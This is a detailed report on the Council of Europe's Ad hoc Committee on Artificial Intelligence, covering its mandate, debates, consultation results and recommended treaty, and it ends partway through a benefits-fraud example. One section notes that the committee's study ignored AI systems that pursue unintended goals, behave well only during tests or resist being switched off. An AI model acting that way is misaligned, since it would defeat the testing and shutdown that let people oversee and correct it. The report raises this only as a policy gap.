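# CAHAI: the Council of Europe's Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence, 2019–2021

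## Why the committee was set up in 2019 and who sat on it

The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, set up the intergovernmental Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) on 11 September 2019 to examine whether a legal framework on artificial intelligence was feasible and what it might contain. CAHAI adopted a feasibility study in December 2020, recommended a binding treaty a year later, and ended on 31 December 2021. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), negotiated the treaty, the 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law.

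### The Council of Europe and its treaties

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union. It was founded in 1949 and had 47 member states in CAHAI's time, 27 of them also in the EU, according to its 2020 leaflet *CAHAI Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. It has had 46 since Russia's exclusion in 2022. Its decision-making body is the Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers or, for most business, their deputies in Strasbourg.

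The EU and the Council of Europe make law differently. The EU can adopt a regulation that applies directly in every member state, sometimes despite a government's vote against it. The Council of Europe instead drafts treaties, usually called conventions, which bind only the states that ratify them. Every member has joined the European Convention on Human Rights, which the court in Strasbourg enforces, but many of the Council's other conventions have far fewer parties. The ministers can also adopt recommendations and declarations, which carry political weight but create no legal obligation.

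Another advantage of a convention is that countries outside the Council can join it, whereas a recommendation is addressed only to member states. Jörg Polakiewicz, the Council's director of legal advice, explained this to CAHAI in July 2020 (summarised in the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report*, 2020). This is a considerable point in favour of a treaty on AI, because the technology's largest developers are mostly American.

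### Five texts without legal force

The Council had been working on AI for more than two years before it created CAHAI. In April 2017 its Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together members of national parliaments, adopted a recommendation on technological convergence, AI and human rights. The recommendation was not binding on any state, because the Assembly can urge the ministers to act but cannot legislate.

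More specialised texts followed. In December 2018 the Council's commission on the efficiency of justice adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems (Council of Europe, 2019). The charter covered courts and their surroundings, and states could ignore its principles without breaking any law. In January 2019 the committee for Convention 108, the Council's data protection treaty, issued guidelines on AI. The treaty was binding, but the guidelines were advice, and they offered little where an AI system caused harm without processing personal data. In February 2019 the ministers warned about automated persuasion in a declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes, but the declaration gave the people subjected to it no new remedy.

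The broadest of these texts was *Unboxing artificial intelligence: 10 steps to protect human rights*, which the Commissioner for Human Rights published in May 2019. Its recommendations applied across sectors and included impact assessments, independent oversight and remedies. Much of what a treaty might contain had therefore already been written down, but states would be obliged to act on it only if they ratified a treaty.

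The political decision came from two meetings in Helsinki during Finland's chairmanship of the Committee of Ministers. A conference in February 2019 discussed AI under the Council's three headings of human rights, democracy and the rule of law. On 17 May the ministers instructed their deputies to examine whether a legal framework was feasible. A speaker at a session covered in Digital Watch's *Human rights & AI wrongs* later called CAHAI the first international effort to go beyond ethics and said that 47 governments had agreed to start work on legal frameworks, which went further than the ministers' instruction.

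### The mandate and the money

The deputies set up the committee at their 1353rd meeting, on 11 September 2019, as the Council of Europe announced. Under its terms of reference, in the Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), CAHAI was to find out whether "a legal framework" for developing, designing and applying AI was feasible, and to work out its "potential elements". It had to consult broadly, base its work on the Council's own standards, and take account of existing international law, work elsewhere, gender and the rights of people with disabilities. The task does not include the word "treaty". A legal framework could have meant a convention, a recommendation or some mixture, and governments spent much of the next two years arguing about which.

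CAHAI had to submit a progress report by 31 May 2020 and finish its work by 31 December 2021. For each of the two full years, the Council budgeted 80,000 euros for plenary meetings, 19,000 for the bureau (the committee's steering group) and 14,600 for working groups. The secretariat had one and a half posts. These were modest resources for a committee of 47 governments, since the meeting budget also had to cover travel, interpretation, translation and printing.

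Because of the pandemic, CAHAI held its second plenary online in July 2020 instead of in Strasbourg in March, as planned. Members approved the progress report in writing, and the ministers approved it on 23 September. According to the Council of Europe's *Publication of the first progress report* (2020), the report contained a roadmap towards a legal instrument, with a feasibility study in December 2020 and consultations and the drafting of elements in 2021. The ministers told CAHAI to continue its work with regard to "synergy and complementarity", in the words of the Council of Europe's account of 2020.

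### Governments, officers and a dispute over the bureau

CAHAI had three classes of seat, but only the members, the governments of the member states, could vote. Each had one vote however many people it sent. The terms of reference called for representatives "of the highest possible rank" with expertise in digital governance. In practice, delegations varied. The July 2021 list of participants, in the Council of Europe's *Rapport de réunion abrégé et liste des décisions* (2021), has eight names for the United Kingdom, a police data analyst for Albania and nobody for Cyprus.

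At the first plenary, in November 2019, the members elected Gregor Strojin, a state secretary in Slovenia's justice ministry, as chair. Peggy Valcke, a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, became vice-chair. Both served until the committee ended. Five others, from Estonia, France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland, joined them on the bureau. The committee appointed Jana Novohradska of Slovakia as its rapporteur on gender equality. Jan Kleijssen, the Council's director for the information society and action against crime, was the senior staff member. He and Claudia Luciani, the director for human dignity, equality and governance, chaired the opening session until Strojin took over.

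On the second day of the first plenary, Russia's delegation asked for a "special status" at bureau meetings, at its own expense, and offered to head a working group (Council of Europe, *Abridged report*, 2019). The committee agreed to let interested states attend bureau meetings without a vote, and Russia, Armenia, Azerbaijan, the Netherlands and Spain joined on those terms. In July 2020 Russia proposed a larger bureau, with support from Germany, Spain, Armenia and Azerbaijan. Andorra objected that only some bureau members would have to pay their own costs. The Czech Republic thought the bureau was already large enough and blocked a consensus on inviting extra states to the next meeting.

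The ministers later raised the bureau from seven seats to nine, and the new seats went to Romania and the United Kingdom. Russia did get a leading role elsewhere when Andrey Neznamov, the expert it had put forward in 2019, became co-chair of the working group on consultation.

### The OECD, UNESCO and the EU

Participants could speak but not vote. Some came from inside the Council, such as the Parliamentary Assembly and the Conference of INGOs, which represents international non-governmental organisations. Others were outside bodies, including the EU, the OECD and UNESCO. Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States also sat as participants, although the Council generally calls them "observer states". Israel joined in 2020.

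Delegations worried from the start about duplicating other organisations' work. The Council of Europe's *Abriged Meeting Report* (2019), on the first plenary, singles out the EU and the OECD as the bodies to coordinate with. The OECD already had a set of AI principles and offered CAHAI its definition of AI. In February 2021 it presented its work on classifying AI systems. One of the two presenters, Marko Grobelnik, belonged to both the OECD's working group and Slovenia's CAHAI delegation, so the two bodies had a direct link besides their formal statements. The plenary told its working groups to take the OECD's work into account.

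UNESCO was drafting a global recommendation on the ethics of AI at the same time, and its representative asked that the two efforts complement each other rather than compete. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency contributed field research on how public bodies and companies used AI.

The European Commission's position was more awkward because it was planning its own AI legislation. It presented its White Paper on AI to CAHAI in July 2020 and announced in December that it would propose rules on high-risk AI in 2021. That proposal became the EU's AI Act. More than half of the states voting in CAHAI were EU members and would soon be negotiating the Act, which would have stronger means of enforcement than the Council of Europe could offer.

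### How observers got in

The remaining seats belonged to observers, who could not vote and paid their own expenses. The network of national human rights institutions had a place under the terms of reference, but most other organisations had to apply. At its first plenary, CAHAI agreed to judge applicants on how representative they were, what they could contribute, and whether they had worked with the Council or similar bodies before.

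Admission required a unanimous decision. If unanimity failed, two thirds of the members could ask for the case to go to the Committee of Ministers, which would then decide by a two-thirds majority. A referral needed the support of 32 of the 47 members, so 16 governments could end an application by withholding theirs.

In July 2020, CAHAI heard three applicants: Article 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression; the European Broadcasting Union, which represents public broadcasters; and Women at the Table, a gender equality organisation. Too few members then supported referral, and the procedure ended there. The secretariat sent the results to delegations in a restricted document, and the public report of the meeting includes no reasons. None of the three is on the participant list for July 2021.

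At its December 2020 plenary, CAHAI voted unanimously to admit three other applicants, the AI policy organisation ALLAI, the International Research Center on Artificial Intelligence and the International Chamber of Commerce, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021). It referred a fourth, Together Against Cybercrime International, to the ministers, and that organisation is also missing from the July 2021 list. In February 2021 the committee admitted two more organisations and referred the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law to the ministers, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report* (2021). The centre is on the July list, so the ministers presumably admitted it. In July the committee also unanimously approved five more applicants, including Global Partners Digital and the Partnership on AI.

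Civil society could also join without going through the vote. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law attended from the first plenary as the representative of the Conference of INGOs, according to its *Responsible AI*.

### The technology companies

Companies could become observers more easily. Digital businesses can join a partnership with the Council through an exchange of letters, and the terms of reference gave observer seats to "partner internet companies" as a class. Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft therefore did not need individual approval from the 47 governments.

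The rules of entry are open to objection because they favoured companies, whether or not they attended. Firms that a future law might restrain had standing places, while a minority of governments could turn away a free-speech organisation. However, company seats carried no vote, and civil society observers also did substantive work. Homo Digitalis (2020), a Greek digital rights group, reported that it was helping to draft three chapters of the feasibility study. The July 2021 list also suggests that lobbyists did not dominate the meetings. Only four of the 25 partner companies and associations had a named delegate (IBM, Microsoft, Telefónica and the European Digital SME Alliance), compared with eight of the 17 civil society, professional and academic observers already admitted.

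Microsoft was the most visible of them. Casper Klynge, its vice-president for European government affairs, spoke at the opening of the December 2020 plenary, alongside the Council's Secretary General, the president of the Assembly and a German state secretary. He supported a legal framework and said that observers had a crucial part in working towards an international convention. His support mattered because it made it harder to present a treaty as a threat to industry. But he gave it before any text existed, and a convention binds states, which then decide what to require of companies.

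The relationship continued after CAHAI ended. In October 2026, the Council of Europe announced an agreement with Microsoft that set out a framework for cooperation to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026). They signed it in Strasbourg (Daws, 2026).

### Plenaries and working groups

CAHAI held six plenary meetings. The dates below come from the Council of Europe's *Plenary Meetings* and, for 2021, from the committee's official page, *CAHAI*.

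| Plenary | Dates | Format | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18–20 November 2019 | Strasbourg | Election of officers, working methods |
| 2nd | 6–8 July 2020 | Online | Expert reports, preparation of the feasibility study |
| 3rd | 15–17 December 2020 | Online | Adoption of the feasibility study |
| 4th | 26 February 2021 | Online | Plan for the public consultation |
| 5th | 5–7 July 2021 | Online | Consultation results, progress of drafting |
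| 6th | 30 November–2 December 2021 | Hybrid | Adoption of *Possible elements*, the final paper |

The February 2021 meeting was an extra one, because the December plenary had wanted more time to discuss the consultation.

Three working groups did much of the drafting. The Policy Development Group first met on 21 September 2020, under Wolfgang Teves of Germany and Zoltán Turbék of Hungary, and prepared the feasibility study. In 2021 it turned to a method for assessing the impact of AI systems on human rights and to the use of AI in the public sector, as the Council of Europe's *The CAHAI PDG holds its 4th online meeting* describes. The Consultations and Outreach Group, which began on 5 October 2020, identified whom to consult, prepared the public consultation and analysed the answers. The Legal Frameworks Group started on 10 February 2021, with Valcke and Riccardo Villa of Italy as co-chairs,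 and worked on the elements of a possible treaty.

Policy and legal work were never clearly divided. In February 2021 the plenary asked both the policy group and the legal group to identify elements for the final paper and to indicate, where they could, which suited a binding text and which did not. Outsiders can follow only part of this work because CAHAI decided at its last meeting to pass the working groups' material to the CAI but not to the general public, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report and List of Decisions* (2021). Papers that were already public were to stay on the Council's website as far as possible.

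## The feasibility study of December 2020

The feasibility study, which CAHAI adopted on 17 December 2020, drew on three reports that independent experts had written for the committee.

### The expert reports

Catelijne Muller, a Dutch lawyer, examined the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), CAHAI drew on her work to describe how constant tracking shifts power towards whoever does the tracking. It also cited her view that companies needed specific legal duties because the ministers' existing recommendation on business and human rights was not enough. Muller led ALLAI, one of the committee's new observers.

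In *Analysis of the International legally binding instruments*, Alessandro Mantelero (2020), a law professor in Turin, asked whether treaties that predate modern AI could still deal with it. He identified the main principles in data protection, health, democracy and justice, restated them for AI and looked for common ground. He also used a February 2020 survey of the Council's departments, which mentioned non-discrimination 15 times, diversity and inclusion 13 times, and human control seven times. The questions were open-ended and every respondent worked for a human rights organisation, so the ranking is weak evidence of what an AI law most needs.

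Mantelero's findings on particular fields are more useful. The Oviedo Convention on biomedicine protects a patient's informed consent, but consent means less when nobody can explain the system behind a treatment. He found no specific provisions on electoral disinformation through social networks in existing texts, binding or otherwise. He also observed that a judge's error affects one case, while a flaw in an AI system shared by courts affects everyone in similar circumstances.

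For the third report, *AI Ethics Guidelines*, the ETH Zurich bioethicists Ienca and Vayena (2020) searched four existing collections, the websites of 45 leading AI companies and the wider web for ethics guidelines. They left out texts by intergovernmental bodies and kept 116 documents. Governments had issued 39 of these, companies 36, academic and research bodies 28, and non-governmental organisations 13. They then identified the ethical principles in each document, partly by hand and partly with software that searched for related words.

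Transparency appeared in 101 of the 116 documents, justice and fairness in 97, avoiding harm in 84, responsibility in 79 and privacy in 74. Dignity and sustainability appeared in only 20 each, and solidarity in ten. No principle appeared in every document, and only 62 documents explicitly called for respect for human rights. The software counted a principle as present if it found a single matching word, so high totals may reflect common wording more than agreement on the principles.

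The documents agreed much less about what to do. Companies tended to treat transparency as the technical problem of making a model's output interpretable, whereas data protection authorities emphasised audits. Larger and more varied datasets might reduce bias, but collecting them conflicts with giving people more control over their data. Ienca and Vayena concluded that voluntary guidelines could not replace binding rules and that companies might promote self-regulation to avoid legislation. CAHAI agreed. But a treaty does not remove these disagreements, and Ienca and Vayena expected them to arise under binding rules too.

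The Council published the three reports in December 2020 in a volume called *Towards Regulation of AI Systems*, with chapters on Israel, Japan and Mexico. The volume was meant to give the negotiators a wider range of national experience and to make the expert work public. In 2021 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, produced a primer on the feasibility study for readers without technical or legal training. The primer's lead author, David Leslie, had just joined CAHAI's bureau for the United Kingdom.

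### The risks CAHAI identified

CAHAI described AI systems as "socio-technical", meaning that their effects depend on the data, the purpose and the organisation using them as well as on the software. But it thought some features set AI apart from other technologies. One was scale. A system that makes one mistake in a thousand decisions would wrong 5,000 people in a population of five million. Another was opacity, since even developers may be unable to trace how a system reached a result, and responsibility is hard to assign when many firms have contributed to the system. CAHAI also warned of feedback loops. If a police force retrains a system on arrests that the system's own predictions led to, an early bias can grow and become harder to detect.

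The study gives examples of rights in the European Convention on Human Rights and the European Social Charter that AI puts at risk. Systems that predict reoffending may judge a defendant by characteristics shared with other people, such as an address or debts. Employers can use AI to set irregular pay or to detect attempts to form a union. Biometric surveillance can identify people at a demonstration and so discourage others from attending. CAHAI was concerned about the use of fake accounts, deepfakes and illegal voter targeting in elections, and about the power of a few private platforms over public debate. It also listed benefits, including better diagnosis and detecting biased human decisions.

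The feasibility study proposed a risk-based approach, with no additional rules for uses that posed no risk to rights, democracy or the rule of law. Where a use posed significant or unknown risks that existing law could not reduce, states should consider restrictions or, if essential, a ban or moratorium. CAHAI called these prohibitions red lines. Its examples were biometric recognition that risks leading to mass surveillance or social scoring, and covert manipulation of individuals. A state could still allow exceptional use under a specific law, in controlled conditions and, where applicable, for a limited time.

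### What the study leaves out about control

CAHAI did not discuss the possibility that a highly capable AI system might pursue goals its developers did not intend and that people might be unable to stop it. This concern was already well known in 2020, partly through books by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The closest CAHAI came was a passing mention of "autonomous cybercrime by machines".

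Some of the study's proposals would still help. Developers would have to make systems accurate, reliable and resistant to attack, and test them before use and throughout their life. Where "necessary and possible", a qualified person should be able to disable a system or change what it does. CAHAI also wanted continuing checks on systems that learn after release, and a precautionary approach where a risk was serious and it was unclear whether the harm could be reversed.

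These safeguards, however, depend on the system not working against them. CAHAI had in mind an official or employee overruling a bad decision, and saw the main dangers as haste and too much trust in the machine. The study does not discuss systems that behave well only during tests or that resist being switched off, and it proposes no extra duties for developers of the most capable models. Because it assesses risk mainly by "application context", it also offers little guidance on a general-purpose model that is dangerous before anyone has chosen an application for it.

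The omission is understandable, because CAHAI's mandate was to apply the Council's standards and its members were dealing with harms that courts and regulators could already recognise. But CAHAI could have addressed the subject, since its mandate covered the design and development of AI as well as its use, and the right to life was on its list.

### The argument that existing law has gaps

CAHAI said there was "no legal vacuum" around AI, because human rights law applies whatever technology a state or company uses. But it argued that this law protects people less well than it appears to.

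CAHAI first pointed out that the rights are general. The right to a fair trial does not specify whether a defendant may examine the software behind a piece of evidence, so judges in different countries could reach different answers. CAHAI suggested spelling out a right to inspect and challenge such evidence. It made a similar point about discrimination. An online shop might charge more to customers who use a particular web browser, which is not a characteristic that discrimination law protects.

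CAHAI then turned to human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and explainability, principles that people need in order to use their rights. Existing treaties did not expressly secure any of these for AI in general. Without them, an applicant rejected by an employer's software may never learn that software was involved, let alone show that it discriminated. CAHAI cited the low number of complaints as a sign that such bias goes undetected. That inference is weak, since complaints would also be rare if the harm were rare. The European Court of Human Rights had not yet decided a case specifically about AI, which could likewise mean either that the harm was rare or that it went undetected.

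Courts mostly protect individuals. A voter can complain about a violation of her own rights, but a disinformation campaign may damage an election without doing provable harm to any one voter. CAHAI called the means of redress for harm to democracy or the rule of law "underdeveloped" and concluded that public authorities had to oversee AI systems that could cause such harm themselves.

Legal protections against automated decisions can fail in practice. Convention 108+, the 2018 revision of the Council's data protection treaty, gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based "solely" on automated processing without having their views taken into account. Suppose a city uses software to screen applications for housing benefit, and the software rates one application as probably fraudulent and recommends refusal. An official with dozens of files to finish that afternoon cannot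 see the reasons and confirms the recommendation. The city can argue that the decision was not based solely on automated processing because an official made it. If a court accepts this, the applicant loses the protection, even though the official added nothing to the software's recommendation.

She would have other protections. The revised treaty, which was not yet in force in 2020, includes a right to know the reasoning behind the processing, and national law would normally allow an appeal. CAHAI's proposed rights would not entirely solve the problem either, because one of them repeats the word "solely". Another would help her more, because it would let her contest any decision that an AI system has "informed" and have a person review it. CAHAI specified that whoever intervenes must have enough time and real authority to override the system.

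### Five legal options

CAHAI compared several ways of filling the gaps.

| Option | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights | Strongest commitment; new rights need not wait for a suitable court case | Binds only states that ratify it; unsuited to detailed duties; adds to an overburdened court |
| Amending existing treaties | Can use regulators and networks already in place | Each treaty covers only part of the problem; amendment is slow |
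| New convention | Specific rights and duties; common rules across borders | States may reject detailed rules or take years to ratify; rigid rules could hold back innovation |
| New framework convention | Easier to agree on broad principles; protocols can add detail later | Wide discretion for states; people depend on national laws to use the rights |
| Recommendations, guidelines and other soft law | Quick to adopt and revise | No effective enforcement |

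The committee also considered combining a protocol on general principles with an update of Convention 108+ that would set out detailed duties. Combining them would have addressed some weaknesses of each, but it would have required two slow procedures, and states had only just finished revising Convention 108.

A convention and a framework convention have the same legal force, but a convention typically creates concrete rights and obligations, while a framework convention commits states to principles and goals and leaves them to choose the means. The benefits applicant could not normally rely on a framework convention in court until her parliament had passed a law to implement it.

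The Council had precedents for both. By late 2020, Convention 108 had 55 parties and the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime had 64, more than the Council's membership. They showed that a Council treaty could become a standard beyond its member states. The Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities combines broad duties with international monitoring. The Oviedo Convention of 1997 works in a similar way, though it is not formally a framework convention. Its main text sets out general principles, and later protocols cover subjects such as human cloning.

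These examples are somewhat selective. CAHAI did not mention that Germany and the United Kingdom had never signed the Oviedo Convention. Elsewhere, in a passage on liability, the study referred to the Council's 1977 convention on product liability, which had still not entered into force. CAHAI did acknowledge the general problem that a government can vote for a treaty, sign it and then never ratify it.

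Political support for a treaty was growing, however. On 22 October 2020 the Parliamentary Assembly called on the ministers to support a "legally binding instrument" on AI, possibly a convention. It wanted the text to cover the whole life of an AI system, apply to everyone involved and include ways to enforce it. Homo Digitalis (2020), an observer, had already endorsed Mantelero's views in its comments on the draft chapter about legal options.

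CAHAI concluded that a suitable framework would "likely" combine binding and non-binding texts. A convention or framework convention would set common principles for all sectors, and separate instruments would deal with fields such as health or justice. CAHAI did not choose between the two kinds of treaty, and it warned that any binding text should not be too prescriptive.

### The December 2020 debate

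The plenary disagreed over even this cautious conclusion. The Netherlands, Sweden, Israel and Russia wanted the study to remain neutral between the possible instruments, according to the Council of Europe's report of the meeting. Canada later joined the Netherlands, Sweden and Israel in asking CAHAI to present the options as alternatives, without recommending one over another, though neither Israel nor Canada had a vote.

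The Netherlands made the fullest case, arguing that binding law was not necessarily the most effective response to AI. It said governments should first learn from practice which rules they needed and whether to apply them to one sector or to all. It considered existing liability law sufficient unless someone demonstrated a gap. It also wanted states to remain free to automate routine administrative decisions and thought the EU should deal with disinformation.

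Germany took the opposite view, saying that effective protection required legal certainty and therefore a new instrument specifically on AI. Belgium said the ministers needed clear guidance and that CAHAI could not ignore the need for more than soft law. Hungary and Poland also supported a binding instrument, possibly with non-binding texts alongside it. Estonia looked for a compromise between a clear message and the doubters' concerns. The chair, Gregor Strojin, agreed that too many options might leave CAHAI with nothing to deliver.

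Japan urged careful consideration before any further step towards a binding text. It pointed out that it is hard to regulate something nobody can define, and preferred to work out responses through use cases, field trials and sandboxes, which are supervised tests of new technology. The United States supported both regulatory and non-regulatory instruments.

Russia asked for a neutral conclusion, but later in the same meeting it backed a comprehensive binding convention. It opposed red lines as too simple for a technology with uses from education to medicine, and proposed a purely risk-based approach instead. It also objected to a single European body for certifying AI systems and insisted that each state decide its own oversight. Russia may therefore have wanted a treaty that set common principles and left enforcement to governments. Most participants accepted red lines, which stayed in the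 study.

Supporters and sceptics of a treaty disagreed over the study's conclusion, and Sweden asked for language that kept the outcome open. The committee settled on a framework that "could include a binding legal instrument, as well as non-binding instruments as appropriate". This left a treaty possible without committing the sceptics to one, and CAHAI then adopted the study unanimously.

### How well the gap analysis answers its critics

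The Netherlands, Sweden and Israel had also complained that the analysis of legal gaps was not clear or thorough enough, and Slovenia, the committee chair's own country, asked for more detail. Switzerland replied that the chapter was reasonable given the limits on length. Those limits were partly political. According to the Council of Europe's record of the meeting where the drafting group reviewed an earlier version, the group's chair, Wolfgang Teves, said the text had to be shorter to be acceptable for presentation to the ministers.

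CAHAI had a good answer to the question of whether gaps exist. The word "solely" in Convention 108+, the treaty's restriction to personal data and the problem in the browser example are specific weaknesses that better guidance on the existing texts would not fully fix. CAHAI responded less fully to the critics' other requests. The Netherlands and Sweden asked which of the rights in the study already existed and which were new, but the final version still lists the right to life alongside a right to refuse interaction with an AI system, and traces only some of the entries to an existing treaty. CAHAI accepted the Dutch demand that any new right be necessary, useful and proportionate, but did not apply that test to each proposal.

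The Dutch objection to a treaty also still holds despite the gap analysis, because a gap in the law does not show which instrument would fill it best. CAHAI had good reason to think soft law alone would fail, since nobody can enforce it. Its case for a framework convention, the form the treaty eventually took, was weaker. CAHAI's first complaint about existing law was that its rights were too general to apply easily to AI, but a framework convention would add further general principles. It could close that gap only if governments then wrote the specific rules themselves.

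## The 2021 consultation and the recommendation for a binding treaty

After adopting the feasibility study, CAHAI had a year to decide what a legal framework should contain. It first consulted outside organisations from 30 March to 9 May 2021.

### Who answered

CAHAI wanted replies from "representative institutional actors", so individuals could not take part, according to the Council of Europe's *Consultation on the elements of a legal framework on AI*. The form's 50 questions, mostly multiple choice or agree-or-disagree, covered the definition of AI, its benefits and risks, gaps in the law, possible new rights and ways of checking compliance. The Council of Europe recorded that one delegation objected to the wording of question 40 when the plenary approved the plan in February. In the published form, question 40 is about banning facial recognition in public spaces.

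The committee received 260 replies. Civil society sent 80, public bodies 73, academia 53, companies 50 and the internet's technical community four, according to the Council of Europe. All but 26 came from organisations based in Europe. The European Commission sent a letter describing its own proposed law.

### What they wanted

The table gives some of the main results from the Council of Europe's *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021), with blank answers counted as no opinion.

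| Statement or proposal | Agree | Disagree | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation by companies is sufficient | 6% | 85% | 9% |
| Existing legal instruments, binding or not, are sufficient | 10% | 74% | 16% |
| People should always know when they are interacting with AI | 82% | 11% | 7% |
| A human judge should review any AI decision in court proceedings | 93% | 3% | 4% |
| Impact assessments belong in a binding instrument | 79% | 13% | 9% |
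| The framework should have its own liability rules | 60% | 9% | 31% |
| States should ban facial recognition in public spaces | 53% | 25% | 22% |

Respondents could also pick up to five kinds of AI system that they thought posed the greatest risk. The scoring of individuals came first with 166 choices, followed by facial recognition for the police (164) and emotion analysis at work (129). ECNL's *AI policy, message delivered* (2021) gives the first two figures as 92% and 91%, but they are 64% and 63% of the 260 replies. ECNL seems to have divided by 180, the highest number on the official chart's axis.

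The secretariat made a more serious mistake when it concluded that 74% of respondents supported a binding instrument. The questionnaire had no question on whether the Council should draft a treaty. The 74% had said that existing instruments were insufficient, and some of them may have wanted only better guidelines. The answers about risk are better evidence. For systems very likely to cause minor harm, 58% chose binding law and 28% self-regulation, although national laws would also have satisfied the 58%.

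The committee's outreach group understated the support for a ban on facial recognition. According to the Council of Europe, the group found "no clear majority in favour or against", although 137 respondents supported a ban and 64 opposed it.

Organisations chose whether to reply to the consultation, so its figures do not measure European opinion, and it is more useful as a collection of arguments than as a poll. Civil society groups had encouraged one another to take part, and ECNL (2021) published a guide with model answers. The mix of respondents mattered because their concerns differed. The word "surveillance" appeared almost 200 times in civil society's comments, just under 20 in the public sector's and barely ten in the private sector's.

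In its reply to the consultation, CDT Europe, the European office of an American digital rights organisation, warned against defining AI as automated decision-making, because software that only extracts information from CVs can still introduce errors that mislead a recruiter. It wanted risk assessments to consider whether people can avoid a system, since a job applicant usually cannot. It supported a moratorium on police facial recognition in high-risk cases until there were robust safeguards. CDT Europe thought a convention would matter most outside the EU, where data protection was weaker, and cited Russia's use of facial recognition to arrest peaceful protesters. The group running the consultation had a Russian co-chair, Andrey Neznamov, who worked on AI regulation at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank.

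### From Hamburg to a recommended treaty

At their Hamburg session on 21 May 2021, before the secretariat had finished analysing the consultation results, the foreign ministers gave priority to work on a legal framework for AI. They told their deputies to examine "the full range of possible options" but to focus on a binding transversal instrument, one covering all sectors, with further texts for particular fields. They wanted negotiations to start by May 2022, according to the Council of Europe's *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2021).

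In 2020 several delegations had asked for neutrality between the legal options, but now their own foreign ministers had indicated a preference, which changed CAHAI's task. Ten days after the Hamburg meeting, the chair, Gregor Strojin, told the legal group that the Council "may engage" in drafting a binding instrument. By late June he was saying that "we are now working towards" one, while keeping an open mind. The Council of Europe recorded that in September the legal group discussed a draft paper on the elements of "a legally binding instrument". In December the plenary recommended one.

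The way CAHAI worked also made agreement easier. Strojin called the paper a "grocery list" for later negotiators, and officials repeatedly reminded delegations that they were not drafting a treaty, so a government could accept an item without accepting any particular wording. The European Commission's proposal for a binding AI law in April 2021 may also have helped, because it gave EU governments less reason to insist that binding rules were premature.

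The sceptics also got some of what they wanted. CAHAI recommended new rights only where "careful examination" showed that existing standards were insufficient, and left details about health, education and social benefits to other texts. It did not choose between a convention and a framework convention, but it leaned towards giving individuals some direct rights as well as placing duties on states, which would have gone further than a treaty of broad principles.

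### What CAHAI recommended

The Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), which CAHAI adopted in December 2021, recommends a binding treaty. The treaty would apply to the development, design and use of AI by public bodies and private companies. Countries outside the Council could join if they shared its standards.

All AI systems would have to meet minimum safeguards, and riskier systems would face stricter duties. CAHAI suggested risk classes such as low, high and unacceptable. Several delegations had argued in September that every AI system carries at least a low risk, and the legal group agreed that basic protections should apply to all of them.

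CAHAI wanted people to know when an AI system made or informed a decision affecting their legal rights or other significant interests, and to have an effective remedy. It also wanted them to know when they were dealing with a machine and to be able to choose a human instead. In the public sector, they would have a right to human review, even of decisions that AI had only "informed". But national law could make exceptions to all these rights, and an authority could refuse a review or withhold information where there were "competing legitimate overriding grounds".

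CAHAI also proposed protection, subject to legitimate limits on disclosure, for whistle-blowers who report AI work that could harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This could be especially valuable inside AI companies, where employees may recognise a danger long before a regulator does.

Supervision was more contentious. Some delegations had called the early proposals for national authorities premature, burdensome and costly, and suggested that states share good and bad practices instead. In its final paper, CAHAI asked negotiators to consider independent, properly funded authorities, which could be existing bodies. Delegations also disagreed about whether civil liability needed international rules, so CAHAI recommended only further study.

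### Red lines

Bans caused the sharpest disagreement. At the legal group's meeting in May and June, some delegations wanted governments to always consider a ban or moratorium when a risk was unacceptable, while others thought safeguards could be enough even for extreme risks. Some argued that social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or characteristics, might have benefits that outweighed its risks.

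In September the group agreed to set criteria for bans without naming any examples. In December CAHAI restored the examples but worded them cautiously, writing that two uses of AI "may require particular attention". One was the use of biometrics to identify or categorise people or infer their emotions, particularly where it leads to mass surveillance. The other was social scoring that determines access to essential services. Even for these, CAHAI allowed for "possible legitimate exceptions".

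A state should consider a ban or moratorium only if it has found an unacceptable risk on an objective basis and no other feasible measure would be "equally efficient". It should be able to lift the ban or moratorium if the risk falls. The test for imposing one is demanding because a company can nearly always propose another safeguard and ask for time to try it. The words "equally efficient" offer some protection, since a safeguard that only reduces the danger would not qualify.

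In July the plenary also had no clear majority on how to regulate research, according to the Council of Europe. In September some members wanted bans to apply only to finished applications, and the group settled on softer wording for research and development. The final paper said that states should also consider the possibility of banning work on systems that pose an unacceptable risk. This provision was weak, but it could have allowed governments to stop a dangerous system before its release, which was difficult under the feasibility study's focus on applications.

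### How HUDERIA would work

CAHAI wanted a standard way to find out how risky a system is. It called this the human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment, or HUDERIA. Every AI system would have a short initial review. A full assessment would follow only if there were clear and objective signs of risk, because it takes time and money. It would have four steps:

1. Identify the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
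2. Assess how likely and how severe the effects are.
3. Establish who is responsible for dealing with them and what part the people affected can play.
4. Choose measures to reduce the harm and keep checking whether they work.

Suppose a city gives each of its 40,000 benefit claimants a fraud score and freezes payments to the 2,000 with the highest scores while inspectors investigate them. The initial review would lead to a full assessment because the system affects many people who depend on the money.

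In the first step, the city identifies risks to privacy, equal treatment and the right to contest a decision. In the second, it tests the system on old cases and finds that only 300 of the 2,000 people flagged had committed fraud. The other 1,700 would lose income during the investigation, and some could fall behind on rent. The city also finds that the system flags immigrants twice as often as other claimants with similar records.

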